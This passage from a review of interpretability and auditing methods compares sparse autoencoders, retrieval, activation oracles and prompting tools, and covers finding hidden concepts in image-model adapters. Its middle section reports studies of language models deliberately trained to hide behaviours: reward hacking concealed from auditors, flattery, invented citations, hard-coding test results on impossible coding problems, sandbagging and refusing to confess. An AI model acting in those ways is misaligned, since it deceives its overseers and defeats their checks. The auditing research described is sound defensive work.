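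Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. In all four generators, the distribution of δ leaned towards suppression. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. Some gaps were specific to one model. For example, Kandinsky failed to draw pans that the other three drew correctly.

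White space on documents is unlikely to be on a list of concepts to test, so this is a good example of an unexpected finding. But the captions complicate the comparison, because if a photo shows a bird feeder and its caption mentions only the bird, a generator that omits the feeder has followed the prompt. Bohacek and colleagues show a case in which the caption did mention the white document. Restricting the comparison to such captions would separate generator failures from caption omissions for other concepts too.

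Rare concepts also differed more between the real and generated images than common ones did. Part of this could be noise, because the average for a rare feature depends on a handful of images. Comparing one half of the real photos with the other would show how large the differences are without a generator. As Bohacek and colleagues point out, the method will also miss any concept that DINOv2 or the SAE represents poorly.

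### Competing ways to discover concepts

An SAE may not have been the best way to find a concept, even if the concept passes a later check. In the LessWrong discussion, a member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering and other unsupervised techniques, and questioned whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's internals or methods that don't need compute-intensive training.

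In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of finding unexpected differences in behaviour between two models, a task called model diffing. One method uses an SAE, and the other has a language model describe the differences. They scored the results on how well the differences generalised and how interesting and abstract they were. An improved version of the language-model method performed about as well as the SAE-based method and typically found more abstract differences. Model diffing is a discovery task, the kind for which Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs.

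A second comparison challenged SAEs and activation oracles together. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, suspected that both mainly store patterns from their training data in compressed form. They therefore built HARP, which keeps the data and searches it. Its database contains 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the surrounding text. Given an activation from an unknown text, a language model uses HARP as follows:

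1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to a and reads their texts.
2. It proposes a common theme, such as music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the theme and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction u.
4. It removes the activation's component along u, as in amnesic probing, and searches again with what remains to find the next theme.

Balasubramanian and Feizi first tested concept discovery. For each of 400 passages from summaries of US bills and from Wikipedia, they averaged Gemma-2-9B's activations and used each method to find five main concepts. A language model judged how much of the passage's content the concepts covered. HARP's concepts covered 1.9 times as much as the SAE's and 1.6 times as much as the oracle's, which often repeated one another.

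HARP did poorly on the bills at first because its database contained few legal texts. Balasubramanian and Feizi then added some, which takes much less compute than retraining an SAE. But they made no such adjustment to the two competing methods, and someone investigating an unfamiliar behaviour might not know which texts to add.

The test also differs from HypotheSAEs, which trains an SAE on the collection under study and looks for concepts that predict an outcome. The main topics of a passage are obvious to a reader, so finding them in activations is a reasonable test of a method but doesn't teach us anything new about the model. HARP's success therefore weakens the case for general-purpose SAEs but doesn't refute the results from HypotheSAEs.

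Balasubramanian and Feizi also ran tests with known answers. The first two rows below use ten concepts from AxBench, and the last two use models trained to conceal a secret word or an assumption about the user's gender:

| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting a concept, all negatives (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting a concept, hard negatives (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
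| Secret word, or something close | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Assumed gender of the user | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP also steered better than the SAE, scoring 0.20 against 0.02, but both did badly. For the secret words, HARP made a single search and named the dominant theme of the texts it found. This came close to the oracle's result, which suggests that much of what the oracle does in this task is a kind of lookup. HARP can only express concepts captured by one direction or a small set of directions, and it needs several calls to a language model for each question.

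### Planted behaviours in language models

Secret words are an example of a planted answer. Researchers train a model to have a hidden property, and another person or program tries to discover it. This tests whether a search can find something the searcher didn't list in advance, and the experimenters can check the result because they know the right answer.

Properties deliberately trained into a model can leave clear traces in its activations. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) trained models to play Taboo, then used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its middle layers. In one model, the probability of the secret word "smile" rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

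In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave an auditing model either tokens or descriptions of SAE features taken from the audited model's internals. Both helped it discover secrets, but the tokens helped more. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, internal methods worked less well than prompting attacks. This is probably because a model can refuse such a question without retrieving the secret, so the secret never appears in its activations. The researchers also found that one way of training the models pushed their activations towards the secret, which made internal methods look unrealistically effective.

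A hidden objective is harder to find than a word. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a language model trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it did so. Three of the teams found the objective. Marks later noted that searching the model's training data by meaning had also worked well, so SAEs weren't essential. Human teams can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

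Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an AI agent and used many more models. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

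The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

In each of the best tools, a second language model wrote many varied inputs, ran the investigated model on them and returned the results. None of these tools used the investigated model's internals. Success rose to 58.0% when the tool had the model continue raw text, 53.2% when it had the model write the user's messages, and 51.6% when it chose the first words of the model's answers. When the agent had to write the inputs for these techniques itself, success stayed at about 35%, so automating the search accounted for much of the benefit.

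The effect of the five tools that did use internals depended on how the models had learned to hide their behaviour. With the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. These averages include a method meant to make models more honest, which led them to confess to faults they didn't have and reduced overall success to 22.3%. Activation oracles were among the better internal tools, but SAEs gave little benefit on average for any type of model.

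SAEs helped in individual cases. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For the version trained on documents, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features for regulation and criticism of government helped the agent choose what to ask about. However, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with the best tools that don't use the model's internals.

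In another case, the SAE returned relevant features but the agent didn't make use of them. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The features were about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have drawn the right conclusion, so the result depends on Claude Haiku 4.5 as well as on the SAE.

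The choice of inputs also matters. For the SAEs, Sheshadri and colleagues recorded activations on 50 general prompts. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may not affect the activations on any of these prompts. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped find this. When a tool had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users from Anthropic. The agent then discovered the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

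Tools that don't use a model's internals are not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators without access to internals could not identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. They also warn that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, so a planted behaviour could be easier to find than one that arose gradually in ordinary training.

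### Undisclosed concepts in image generators

People who share image models often distribute a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that teaches an existing generator a new subject or style. The uploader may not disclose what the adapter teaches the generator to draw, such as a real person's face. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) presents SCOPE, a method for finding such concepts that starts from the adapter's weights.

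An adapter adds a matrix ΔW to a layer's weights, so an input z changes the layer's output by ΔWz. The size of the change is

‖ΔWz‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ²(vⱼᵀz)²

The vⱼ are perpendicular directions in the input, and the σⱼ measure how strongly the adapter responds to each. If σ₁ is 10 and σ₂ is 1, an input of length 1 contributes 100 to the sum if it lies along v₁ and 1 if it lies along v₂. SCOPE assumes that the main subject of the training images determines the strongest directions. It first searches, without generating images, for combinations of words whose representations align with these directions. It then generates images from the best candidates with and without the adapter, and favors prompts whose images with the adapter are consistent with one another and different from those without it.

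To score a prompt, Qiu and colleagues measured the average CLIP distance between its images and reference images of the hidden subject. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and they treated anything up to 0.3 as a success. On adapters for real people, invented people and anime characters, the results were:

| Method | What it uses | Average distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCOPE | Adapter's weights and generated images | 0.114 |
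| PEZ | Example images of the hidden subject | 0.183 |
| VisDiff | Differences between images with and without the adapter | 0.383 |
| SCOPE without the search through the weights | Randomly chosen words and generated images | 0.393 |

VisDiff was the best of four earlier methods that weren't given the subject. SCOPE beat even PEZ, which needs pictures of the answer. The last row shows that the weights provide most of the benefit. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the strongest directions with random ones, the distance rose to 0.334, so the choice of directions matters, not just the smaller search.

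Many adapters respond to a trigger word that resembles the subject's name, which makes the search easier. For example, the best prompt for an adapter of the video game character Chun-Li included the invented word "chunligirl". Qiu and colleagues separately trained pairs of adapters on the same images, one with a readable name and one with a meaningless string. The average distance rose from 0.129 with the readable names to 0.252 with the meaningless strings, which is much worse but still below their cutoff. The scores may be somewhat optimistic, because the same CLIP model helped choose the prompts and measured the result. SCOPE also looks for one dominant subject, so it could miss a second one.

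In *Beyond the Prompt*, Zheng and Fang (2026) studied what an auditor can learn from images and their prompt alone. In one of their six cases, the prompt mentions a president writing a speech, and the images show a bald president in a red tie. Their method, EmbGA, evolves a sequence of ten tokens to add to the prompt, increasing the prompt's CLIP similarity to the images. A language model then rated each token as explicitly related to the hidden concept (1 point), implicitly related (0.5) or unrelated (0).

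EmbGA had the highest average when every method could search extensively, but that average was only 0.088, equivalent to fewer than one clearly relevant token in ten. Zheng and Fang say that this isn't reliable recovery. They also made the test images by stating the hidden concept in the prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, so no generator had learned a hidden association. The six methods they compared with EmbGA didn't include an obvious alternative, which is to ask a vision-language model what the images share that the prompt doesn't mention.

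SCOPE and EmbGA solve different problems, so their scores aren't comparable. Still, access to internals clearly helped with the adapters, whereas the best tools in *AuditBench* didn't use it. One probable reason is that an adapter's weights contain only what changed, while the activations in *AuditBench* also reflect everything else the language model was doing. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues that supports this explanation. In that study, an agent that compared a language model's activations before and after finetuning identified the subject of the finetuning significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. This comparison requires a copy of the model from before the change, which an auditor won't have if the behaviour was there from the start.
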